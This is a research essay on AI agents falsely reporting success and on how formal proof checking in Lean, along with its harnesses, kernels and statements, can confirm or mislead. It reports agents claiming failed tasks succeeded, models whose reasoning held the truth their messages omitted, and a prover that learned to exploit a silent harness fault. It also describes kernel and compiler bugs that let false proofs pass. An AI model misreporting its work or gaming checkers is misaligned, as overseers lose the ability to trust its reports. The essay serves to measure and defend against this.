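Researchers disagree about what to call a false report when the evidence against it is already in the model's context, and the terms they use imply different explanations for why the model made it.

A false report of success could reasonably be called a "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues count answers that contradict the user's prompt as "intrinsic" hallucinations. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the word was in the prompt and has only one D. A long build log gives a model many more chances to make this kind of mistake.

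If false success claims were only misreadings, however, models should sometimes make the opposite mistake and report that a finished proof is incomplete. In the study of mechanical parts, agents that had seen measurements of the final version made five false success claims, but they always claimed success when the part was correct. Five cases are too few to settle the question, and a model that misread results out of overconfidence would also claim false success more often than it missed a real one.

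Smyth and colleagues prefer the term "overclaiming", which they define as asserting an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. They separate it from hallucination because the evidence against an overclaim is the agent's record of its own actions. That record is also part of the model's input, however, so overclaiming is hard to distinguish from intrinsic hallucination, in which the output contradicts the input. "Overclaiming" describes the report accurately without requiring a guess about intent, but it does not explain why the model made the report.

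It can also be hard to decide whether a model has overclaimed. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on real requests for scientific work, three judges assessed each of 1,602 runs. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%.

"Dishonesty" is a stronger charge because it requires that the model recognized its message was false or misleading. The transcripts from Claude Opus 4 and o3 are the best evidence for it, since in both the model's reasoning contains the truth but its message omits it. Anthropic's card also uses the phrase "lying about code output" for a problem that staff reported while testing the models.

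Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model recognizes, though. Højmark and colleagues caution that it often does not correspond clearly to what the model then does. ProofGrid also suggests that a model may reject a step in one context and accept it in another, so a correct answer to a later question does not prove that the model recognized the error when it wrote the report.

A few experiments could help to separate these explanations:

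| Experiment | Expected result if the model misreads the evidence | Expected result if it seeks reward for apparent success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether any goals are open just before the model writes its report | It gives the wrong answer | It may give the right answer and still claim success |
| Repeat the checker's last error immediately before the report | False claims mostly stop | Many false claims continue |
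| Change what the model believes the grader rewards, with the same log | Little change | False claims rise or fall with the belief |
| Give the model finished proofs as well as unfinished ones | Some finished proofs reported as incomplete | Errors almost all in the direction of success |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Asking about open goals could prompt the model to report them, and repeating an error could suggest to the model that someone is watching. Changing the model's beliefs while keeping the log the same is the most informative test, because it varies the incentive but not the evidence. Højmark and colleagues have shown that this method works for promises. To adapt it to proofs, a researcher could give each copy of a model the same Lean file with one goal open, along with the checker's error, and compare the reports.

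## Why prose benchmarks give a weaker test

The experiments proposed above would use a Lean file because Lean's result does not depend on how the model describes its work. Most hallucination tests use prose answers instead, and a grader, now usually another language model, has to decide whether each answer is right. The table compares two common kinds of prose test with a formal one.

| | Short factual questions | Proofs in prose | Proofs in Lean |
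|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must produce | A name, number or date, or an admission that it does not know | A written argument | Code that proves a fixed formal statement |
| Who decides | A language model compares the answer with a reference answer | An expert or a language model reads the argument | The kernel, followed by an axiom audit |
| What counts as an error | An answer that contradicts the reference | A gap or false step that the grader considers serious | A step the kernel rejects, a placeholder or a forbidden axiom |
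| Would another laboratory agree? | Usually, if it has the same reference answers | Often not | Yes, with the same statement, Lean version and permitted axioms |

### Factual questions with short answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer without tools and are told that it is better not to answer than to be wrong.

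A second language model compares each answer with the reference and puts it in one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a model that says it isn't certain has not attempted the question. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main scores are:

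- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. It is calculated in the same way as the share of rejected proof attempts that a model falsely claims succeeded. In the net score, a model loses a point for a wrong answer but gets no penalty for admitting it does not know, which is the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues recommend.

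In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the current version. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), shows Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so even the leading model gives a wrong answer more often than it declines to answer.

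The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions. A highly accurate model can also guess often. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

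Another laboratory with the same questions and reference answers would probably get similar results, because matching a short answer requires little judgment. The grader still has some influence, since the hallucination rate would rise if it classed "25" as incorrect instead of partially correct. A more basic limit is that the benchmark tests what models remember rather than how they report work they have just done.

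### Why prose proofs are hard to grade

A grader can check a date against a reference answer, but a valid proof may differ from the reference solution, so the grader has to check the argument itself. Mathematicians also leave out steps they expect readers to fill in, so the grader has to decide whether a missing step is routine or the main difficulty of the problem. Two competent graders can disagree about that.

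Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, studied what goes wrong in such proofs. They started from First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers had never been public. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, among the strongest models of the time, failed nearly all of them while producing long, confident proofs. From comments by the mathematicians who posed the questions, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee identified four ways of failing:

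- The model cites a paper or lemma that does not exist.
- It presents an unproved key claim as background knowledge, without a citation. They call this "premise smuggling".
- It solves an easier problem and presents the result as a solution to the original.
- It gets each local step right but never shows that the steps fit together.

The researchers then used a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to generate eight proofs for three of the ten questions. All eight were wrong or incomplete. Of their 22 citations, 16 matched real papers and checks on the other six were inconclusive, so no fabrication was confirmed. But every proof had at least one key step with no support.

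One of the questions is whether the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory, is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both give probability zero to the same events. The answer is no. In one proof, the model wrote that the measure is equivalent to a simpler one and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That is false, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

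Checking citations cannot catch this error, because the model cited nothing. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee therefore built a second tool, which searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and has a language model decide whether each sentence needed a proof. All five sentences it flagged were real gaps, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had used a real theorem or formula where it does not apply, without any of the phrases the tool searches for.

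Eight proofs from one model are too few to show how common each failure is. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose questions on which First Proof had already recorded invented citations or smuggled premises, and they judged for themselves what counted as a gap. However, First Proof's comments do describe invented citations by the stronger models.

In Lean, a model could not support a proof just by calling a claim a "fundamental result", because the build, the axiom audit and a comparison with the requested statement would together expose the missing support. The comparison also shows when a model has solved an easier problem. If individual steps do not fit together, a goal stays open.

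### How well models grade proofs

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models grade proofs. Experts with doctoral training marked 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. They read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. Ten models then judged the same proofs.

The main score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on valid proofs and on invalid ones, so a grader that accepts everything scores 0. A model gets credit for rejecting a proof only if its reasons agree with the experts' analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score, 65.1 out of 100.

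Most of the models were too lenient. When only the verdict is counted, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but also 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted only 27% of the invalid proofs but rejected 21% of the valid ones. Of its 95 wrongful rejections, 94 were due to excessive strictness, such as treating a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

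With error rates like these, a model's score depends heavily on who grades it. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 60 are valid and 40 are not:

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 11 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58 | 25 | 83% |

Two laboratories using different graders could publish scores 25 points apart for the same 100 proofs. GPT-5.5 gives the wrong verdict on almost a quarter of the proofs, and its figure is close to the true 60% only because it accepts nearly as many incorrect proofs as it rejects correct ones. The graders might differ less on ordinary proofs, since Kong and colleagues chose these proofs because an automatic grader had been inconsistent on them.

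A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues required sound reasons as well as a correct verdict, accuracy on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Skill at writing proofs does not guarantee skill at checking them. GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs, but 74 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted contained a reasoning error.

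Training improves the grading. Kong and colleagues trained a specialized grader on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs. They accept a proof only if the grader approves it in eight separate readings. On 94 held-out proofs, the grader scored 82.1 for the verdict alone, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. It still accepted 15% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21% of the valid ones.

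An open problem has no reference solution to help the grader. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) had three models work separately on an unsolved question about error-correcting codes. All three models then reviewed each claimed solution, including the model that had written it. In 3 of the 12 reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved a proof that GPT-5.4 rejected. Gemini's praise included "mathematically rigorous, complete, and elegantly resolves the open problem". A system with Gemini as its only judge would have announced a solution three times. No expert has examined the three proofs, so it is not known which judge was right.

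The third reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7, returned an error or an unreadable response in 10 of the 12 reviews, and the software recorded each of these as a rejection. A solution needed approval from all three reviewers, so the system could not have accepted a correct proof in those ten cases. The stored verdicts did not distinguish technical faults from mathematical objections.

### Confident messages and the judges who read them

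A judge that reads the full record of an agent's work usually also reads the agent's claim of success. Advani studied the claims and the judges in June 2026, using tasks where a program checks the result.

The highest rate of false success comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use apps for email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it records a status of "success" or "fail", and separate tests check whether the apps are in the required state. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status.

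Advani excluded two of the four agent designs from this figure because they recorded "success" every time they finished. The figure also omits runs in which an agent stopped without recording a status. The other two designs had 1,042 such runs, and counting them as failures would lower the share to 49%. The models, which included GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were old by 2026 standards. These two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times and were right in only 29% of those cases, so their success claims were still poor evidence.

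Tau2-bench covers newer models, which act as customer service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compares the final state of the database with the state the task requires. The agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. Of these failures, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success, such as that a refund had gone through, 753 ended with an admission or a request to hand the case to a person, and 361 were ambiguous. The share of failures that ended with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

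In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures were false successes. That check may have discouraged false claims, but Advani cautions that the tasks differ in other ways too.

Advani then had five language models judge a sample of 295 tau2-bench conversations and scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge gives a higher failure score to a random false success than to a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message, compared with 0.58 when the message was included. Four of the five judges did better without the message, although some of the differences were tiny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 when it was given the full conversation and the exact requirements of the task.

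The effect of the message was clearer when Advani compared false successes with honest failures. Every judge tended to rate the honest failures as worse, though both groups had failed and a good judge would rate them about equally. In a smaller experiment, Advani had a model rewrite honest closing messages as confident reports of success and left everything else unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts in 11 of 45 cases.

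A judge of prose can therefore be influenced by the claim it is supposed to test. Proofs written in prose carry the same risk, since a phrase such as "by a standard argument" can make a missing step look routine. Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof, so such a phrase can't affect the result.

Advani reports that judges also did badly on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, with a best AUROC of 0.54. This is weak evidence against the judges because the sample compared false successes with honest failures only, and a perfect judge would have rated all of them as failures.

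### What a formal benchmark does differently

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 problems from graduate and advanced undergraduate mathematics. Six experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person checked each statement against the original problem. A model receives each problem in prose and in Lean, and has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, run code and submit a proof.

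Lean then accepts or rejects the proof. The evaluation harness also rejects any submission that contains `axiom` or `local instance`, since a model could use either to get around the check. Nobody has to judge whether an omitted step is routine, because the model has to supply the step or invoke a lemma or tactic that does.

In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of the theorems. Vals AI now runs the benchmark as ProofBench and scores systems on a private set of 100 problems. As of October 29, 2026, four systems had scored 100%: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialized system from Logical Intelligence. Vals AI runs `#print axioms` on every accepted proof and gives no credit for one that depends on `sorryAx`.

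An earlier run of AlephProver offers a rare chance to compare success claims directly with a checker's verdicts. AlephProver reported that it had proved all 100 theorems. Vals AI recompiled every proof and scored the run at 99, because one proof had a hole. AlephProver had used up its $75 budget on that theorem, which concerns the dimension of intersections in algebraic geometry. It later proved the theorem for $113 under a higher limit.

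One of the service's 100 success claims was therefore false, and it came from the only attempt that failed. A reader might have had trouble finding the gap. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, needed about 450 lines of supporting theory to prove the same theorem.

Two laboratories that ran the same proof file with the same version of Lean would get the same verdict. They might report different scores, though, because people choose the scoring rules. Vals AI initially rejected proofs that used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code as well as the kernel. It later accepted them because the instructions had not forbidden the tactic, and this changed the scores of seven models by one problem each.

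Outsiders also cannot repeat the whole test, because the problems are private. The research organization Epoch AI publishes ProofBench scores too, but it takes them from Vals AI's leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm the results.

### Objections to formal tests

Formal tests cover only what someone can state in a proof assistant. Ravi and colleagues restricted their benchmark to problems that could be stated and proved with the existing Mathlib. Xu and colleagues relied on language models as judges because little of the mathematics around their open problem has been formalized. Lean also can't check facts outside mathematics, such as the date of a court case.

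The results of formal tests apply only within a limited range. A model that reports accurately on its Lean proofs might still invent facts, so these tests cannot replace AA-Omniscience. But the verdicts are no less reliable within that range, and the Fermat project shows that it now includes some very long proofs.

A second objection is that formal tests mix mathematical ability with skill in Lean. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-ProofBench*, tested this with 100 undergraduate and 100 doctoral-level theorems in mathematical analysis. Three models tried each theorem once in prose and 32 times in Lean:

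| Model | Undergraduate, prose | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, prose | Doctoral, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 graded the prose proofs and probably accepted some that are wrong. But even if it accepted a quarter of all invalid proofs, GLM-5.1 would still have produced at least 86 valid undergraduate proofs and 66 doctoral ones. Grading errors of that size cannot explain the gap, so much of it must come from the difficulty of writing Lean. In *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark of software verification in Lean, the first error in 49% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed attempts was a name that Lean did not recognize.

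This is a serious problem for anyone who uses Lean scores to measure mathematical ability. It matters much less for studying false success claims, because those claims are about the Lean proof. A model that understands the mathematics but cannot write the code should report that its Lean proof failed. Poor Lean skills also give researchers more failed attempts to study. The ProofBench scores show that the problem has shrunk for the strongest models, at least when they can search Mathlib and run their code.

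The usual pass-or-fail scoring of formal benchmarks has a different weakness because it does not record what the model claimed. DeepSeek V4 scores 16% on ProofBench. It rarely submits a proof, but nearly all the proofs it submits are correct. A model that submitted 100 proofs and got 16 right would have the same score, although its submissions would be far less trustworthy. AA-Omniscience is better in this respect because it counts wrong answers separately from unanswered questions.

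Formal benchmarks could easily check a model's claim to have finished a proof, because the proof checker already supplies the verdict, which is the most laborious part to obtain for prose proofs. The harness would only need to require a fixed label from the model, such as "proved" or "not proved", with each submission and store it beside the checker's result.

Some tasks outside mathematics also have firm verdicts. AppWorld and tau2-bench use programs that check the database and, like Lean, ignore the agent's message, so they avoid the main weakness of a judge that reads prose. These programs check less than a kernel does, because they look at the final state of the database and not at how the agent reached it. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the successes reported on an earlier version of tau2-bench involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required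 policy check.

A proof checker's kernel checks every step of a proof, so a model cannot pass by reaching the right conclusion through an invalid argument. But both proof checkers and prose benchmarks depend on people to specify the goal correctly, and a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is supposed to express.

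## Where a passed check can still mislead

A model's success claim can be wrong even when a check confirms it. The evaluation harness may misinterpret Lean's output, a bug may let the kernel accept an invalid proof, or the formal statement may differ from the theorem the user asked for. A count of false success claims would miss these cases because it counts every confirmed claim as true.

### The harness: proofs that Lean never recorded

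At the end of April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and reported that it had solved 49 PutnamBench problems, a record at the time. Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) preserves the discussion on the Lean community's forum. Wang Jingting noticed that both proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a suitable lemma, and otherwise proved almost nothing. Marco Dos Santos ran one of them through the Kimina Lean Server, a separate program for checking proofs in bulk. The server found no errors but classed the proof as incomplete because it depended on `sorry`. Pietro Monticone then tested both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that neither was complete.

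Forum members also checked DeepSeek's 439 published solutions to miniF2F, a set of school-competition problems, and found one more faulty proof. The other 438 passed an axiom audit, so DeepSeek's miniF2F scores hardly changed.

DeepSeek's harness seems to have relied on Lean's messages. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, said that the earlier harness looked for warnings and errors, and expected the new one to do the same. In old versions of Lean, however, `apply?` could fail without producing a message and hide the messages that should have followed. The build appeared to succeed, but Lean had never recorded the theorem, so trying to display it produced an error.

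Some participants at first described this as a soundness bug, meaning a fault that lets the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Massot objected that the kernel had worked correctly and that the main fault was in a harness that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof.

The model probably learned to use the fault during training. Thomas Zhu first thought the pattern was a coincidence, but reconsidered after finding that a library function unrelated to the problems helped trigger the fault, and that the smaller version of the model had used this function "completely out of the blue". Reinforcement learning could produce such a habit without any intent to deceive, because it rewards whatever the harness accepts. According to Vamshi and Yang, DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report that the model exploited the fault.

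An axiom audit catches these proofs, but the forum discussion also uncovered a fault in the audit. In Lean 4.19.0, `#print axioms` could report that a theorem used no axioms when it depended on `sorry`. Lean still printed an error about the theorem, so the build failed. A harness must therefore require both a successful build and a clean audit, since each can catch a fault that the other misses.

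#### An audit of every accepted proof

The audit that Vamshi and Yang published in August 2026 covered every compiled proof from DeepSeek's model, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover. It removed proofs only from DeepSeek's model, and only on PutnamBench. DeepSeek's model tried the same pattern on 1 of 200 problems in one physics benchmark, but none of those attempts compiled. The researchers used Lean 4.15.0, which does record the faulty theorems but lists `sorryAx` among their axioms. The table shows how many of PutnamBench's 659 problems two of the provers solved.

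| | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, before the audit | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, after the audit | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts per problem | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| 32 attempts with tree search | 27 | 16 | 26 |
| 128 attempts per problem | 18 | 10 | 22 |
| 128 attempts with tree search | 44 | 25 | 36 |

With tree search, DeepSeek's model solved far fewer problems than Goedel-Prover. It had seemed to solve more until the audit showed that many of its proofs were incomplete. Without tree search, raising the DeepSeek model's attempts from 32 to 128 added only one problem with a real proof, although it had appeared to add five.

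Lean's developers have since fixed the fault, but a harness can still have it years later, because researchers often keep using an old version of Lean so that their benchmarks and earlier results still work. When the forum member RexWang moved DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs to Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because the library had renamed theorems.

#### Axioms in the benchmark files

A harness can also fail because of the files it gives to the model. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, June 2026) audits five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several exist in competing versions. The researchers ran automatic checks on 13 versions, which contain 10,318 problems in total, many of them duplicates.

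The checks raised 4,833 warnings. The software confirmed the fault in 398 cases, for example by finding numbers that make a theorem false. The other warnings point to patterns that often cause trouble, and some are false alarms. Neither total is an error rate, because the versions overlap and one problem can raise several warnings.

ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, accounts for 208 of the 398 confirmed faults. Nearly all of those 208 involve axioms or `sorry` in the problem files. A model may be able to cite such an axiom or unproved theorem instead of writing a proof.

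Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend writing benchmark problems with `proof_wanted`, a keyword that states a theorem without making it available to other proofs. They also recommend that harnesses use repaired versions of Lean and audit the axioms of accepted proofs. The strictest checks matter most during training, because the model can learn to exploit a loophole.

### The kernel and the compiler

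Even a careful harness depends on the kernel being correct. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

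Lean's creator described the repair a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, the same day.

Lean's kernel did not check part of certain unusual definitions. Lean's elaborator does check that part, so only code that bypassed the elaborator and sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug. The bug affected every release before 4.32.2, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in a public register of software vulnerabilities. An axiom audit could not reveal the bug, because the proof of a contradiction used no axioms.

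De Moura names no genuine theorem that relied on the bug. Ordinary proofs go through the elaborator, so they are unlikely to have relied on it by accident. However, the postmortem doesn't describe a search for affected theorems.

#### A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a different fault. It shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem, with the blue check marks that signal success in the editor. The company's researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review.

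The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string of text. In an extreme case, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A proof could combine the two results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Lean could then derive any statement from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The proof reached a false conclusion through `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code, and not through a bug in the kernel. An audit of the proof therefore lists an extra axiom with `_native` in its name. Such an axiom is often harmless. A harness that permits `native_decide`, as Vals AI's does, would need some other way to reject the proof.

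All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault. About 90 minutes after the report, a developer proposed a fix for the part that threatened memory safety, and the team adopted it within roughly three hours. Another developer removed the remaining disagreement between the two definitions five days after the report. Trail of Bits does not name any genuine result that depended on the fault. The demonstration has no bearing on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of the same theorem, which is separate code.

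The three faults leave different evidence:

| | DeepSeek's accepted proofs | The Collatz disproof | The short Fermat "proof" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the fault | Lean's messages | The kernel | Compiled code |
| Did the kernel accept the theorem? | No in Lean 4.9.0; yes, with `sorryAx`, in 4.15.0 | Yes | Yes, with an extra axiom |
| Result of an axiom audit | An error, or `sorryAx` | Nothing unusual | An axiom with `_native` in its name |

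#### Comparator and independent kernels

The Collatz disproof is the hardest of these to detect, because only a different kernel could reject it. Lean can export a finished proof as data for another program to check. The best-known independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust. Using two kernels should help because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the other.

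Lean's `comparator` tool also works from an exported proof. It compares the theorem with a trusted version and limits which axioms the proof can use. It also keeps the model's code away from the final check, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and a malicious program could interfere with a kernel running in the same process.

That separation protected comparator's users from a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release notes of July 22. But someone could exploit the Collatz bug even against comparator, as the Lean (2026) notes of July 28 acknowledge. Later Lean release notes explain that some kernel bugs carry over into the exported proof, so comparator also needs an external checker such as nanoda.

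Even nanoda had accepted Kumar's proof, because the week-old version had a bug unrelated to the one in Lean's kernel. That version checked the part of the definition that Lean's kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted what the proof put there. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had already fixed it. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

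In his Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Isabelle's original developer, Lawrence Paulson, treats the episode as evidence against independent re-checking. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an invalid proof after a proof assistant's kernel accepted it. Isabelle does not normally store proof terms for a second checker, and Paulson argues that doing so takes a lot of memory and provides little protection.

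De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and a current version of either program would have stopped it. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more faults in Lean's kernel. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This is better evidence for a second kernel than Paulson had when he wrote, two days before de Moura's postmortem. But these faults came from a deliberate search, so they don't show that nanoda has ever kept mathematicians from accepting a false result.

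#### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean 4.35.0 added the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do. A stricter setting runs four more kernels, including nanoda and con-leche. Con-leche comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer.

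The consistency proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so an error in that kernel could in principle affect it. A compiler bug could also make con-leche behave differently from the code that Claude proved correct. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way.

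Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura points out that some projects are now far larger. One exceeds 50 million lines, about 20 times the size of Mathlib, and the current method of exporting whole projects does not work well at that scale.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche when they rushed to check the proof.

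Breitner also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. This is reassuring about kernel bugs, which take considerable effort to exploit. But there is still reason for caution, because DeepSeek's prover used the `apply?` fault without being asked.

### The statement: a complete proof of a different theorem

Checking a proof with more kernels cannot show that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of problems. Nobody had noticed that the formal version in Lean was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended until Harmonic's Aristotle system found a trivial proof. Even if a model correctly reported that it had proved the formal version, a reader would be wrong to conclude that it had solved Erdős's problem.

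In an extreme case, a theorem can have assumptions that are never all true:

```lean
theorem every_number_is_seven (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts a proof of a theorem that assumes a natural number is less than 0, even though no such number exists, because anything follows from an impossible assumption. The theorem's name may suggest a remarkable result, but Lean doesn't check whether the name fits the statement. In an early version of a CombiBench problem, one hypothesis similarly contradicted a fact that Lean can prove in a single step, so a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

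#### The Xena Project's tests and OpenAI's papers

The Xena Project proposed four tests in November 2026 for anyone who sees the claim that Lean has checked a proof:

- The formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.
- The code compiles.
- The proof uses only the expected axioms.
- A second kernel accepts it.

The post was partly a response to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers the month before, many of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. The post explains that nobody had yet run all four tests on many of the papers with Lean code, so the code alone did not show that those papers were right. The author had no reason to expect failures and did not report any.

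Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had claimed only that the code accompanied the paper. In some cases the code covers intermediate results, perhaps because OpenAI published before the formalization was finished. For example, one paper reports a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves a corollary from the paper, which the author calls an impressive result in itself.

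The 38 cases show how a reader could form a false belief from two true statements, namely that a paper proves a conjecture and that it comes with Lean code that compiles. They are not false claims by OpenAI, and they don't show that the papers' main theorems are wrong.

A small website, Artificial Wasteland, applied the four tests to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages, since corrected, claimed more than the files prove. This is one site's account of its own errors, but it shows that a kernel's approval is little evidence that the prose describing a result is accurate.

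#### Statements that take thousands of lines

A person who knows Lean can sometimes find a mismatch by reading a few lines, as with the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. The Xena Project post describes a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, an important open problem in geometry, that uses more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

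The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of a much larger result, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases on the list.

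According to the post, the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that it found a proof. The proof is some evidence, because a mistake that made the statement false would have prevented a valid proof. But it doesn't rule out a mistake that left the statement true but too weak, as happened with Erdős's Problem 124, where the mistake made the theorem easier.

#### How common are faulty statements?

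In their benchmark audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found faults that make some problems impossible and others easy. Many come from Lean's conventions. Lean assigns a value even to calculations that ordinarily have none, so 2/0 equals 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 also equals 0. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean.

In other cases, the original problem is wrong. One ProverBench problem gives a formula for all whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. In the formula, x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3, where u = y − 2x. This fails for the solution x = 1, y = 4, where u = 2, because 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula swaps the two terms, so that u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which holds for this solution with n = 1. The Lean version copies the mistake and also omits the condition that u = y − 2x.

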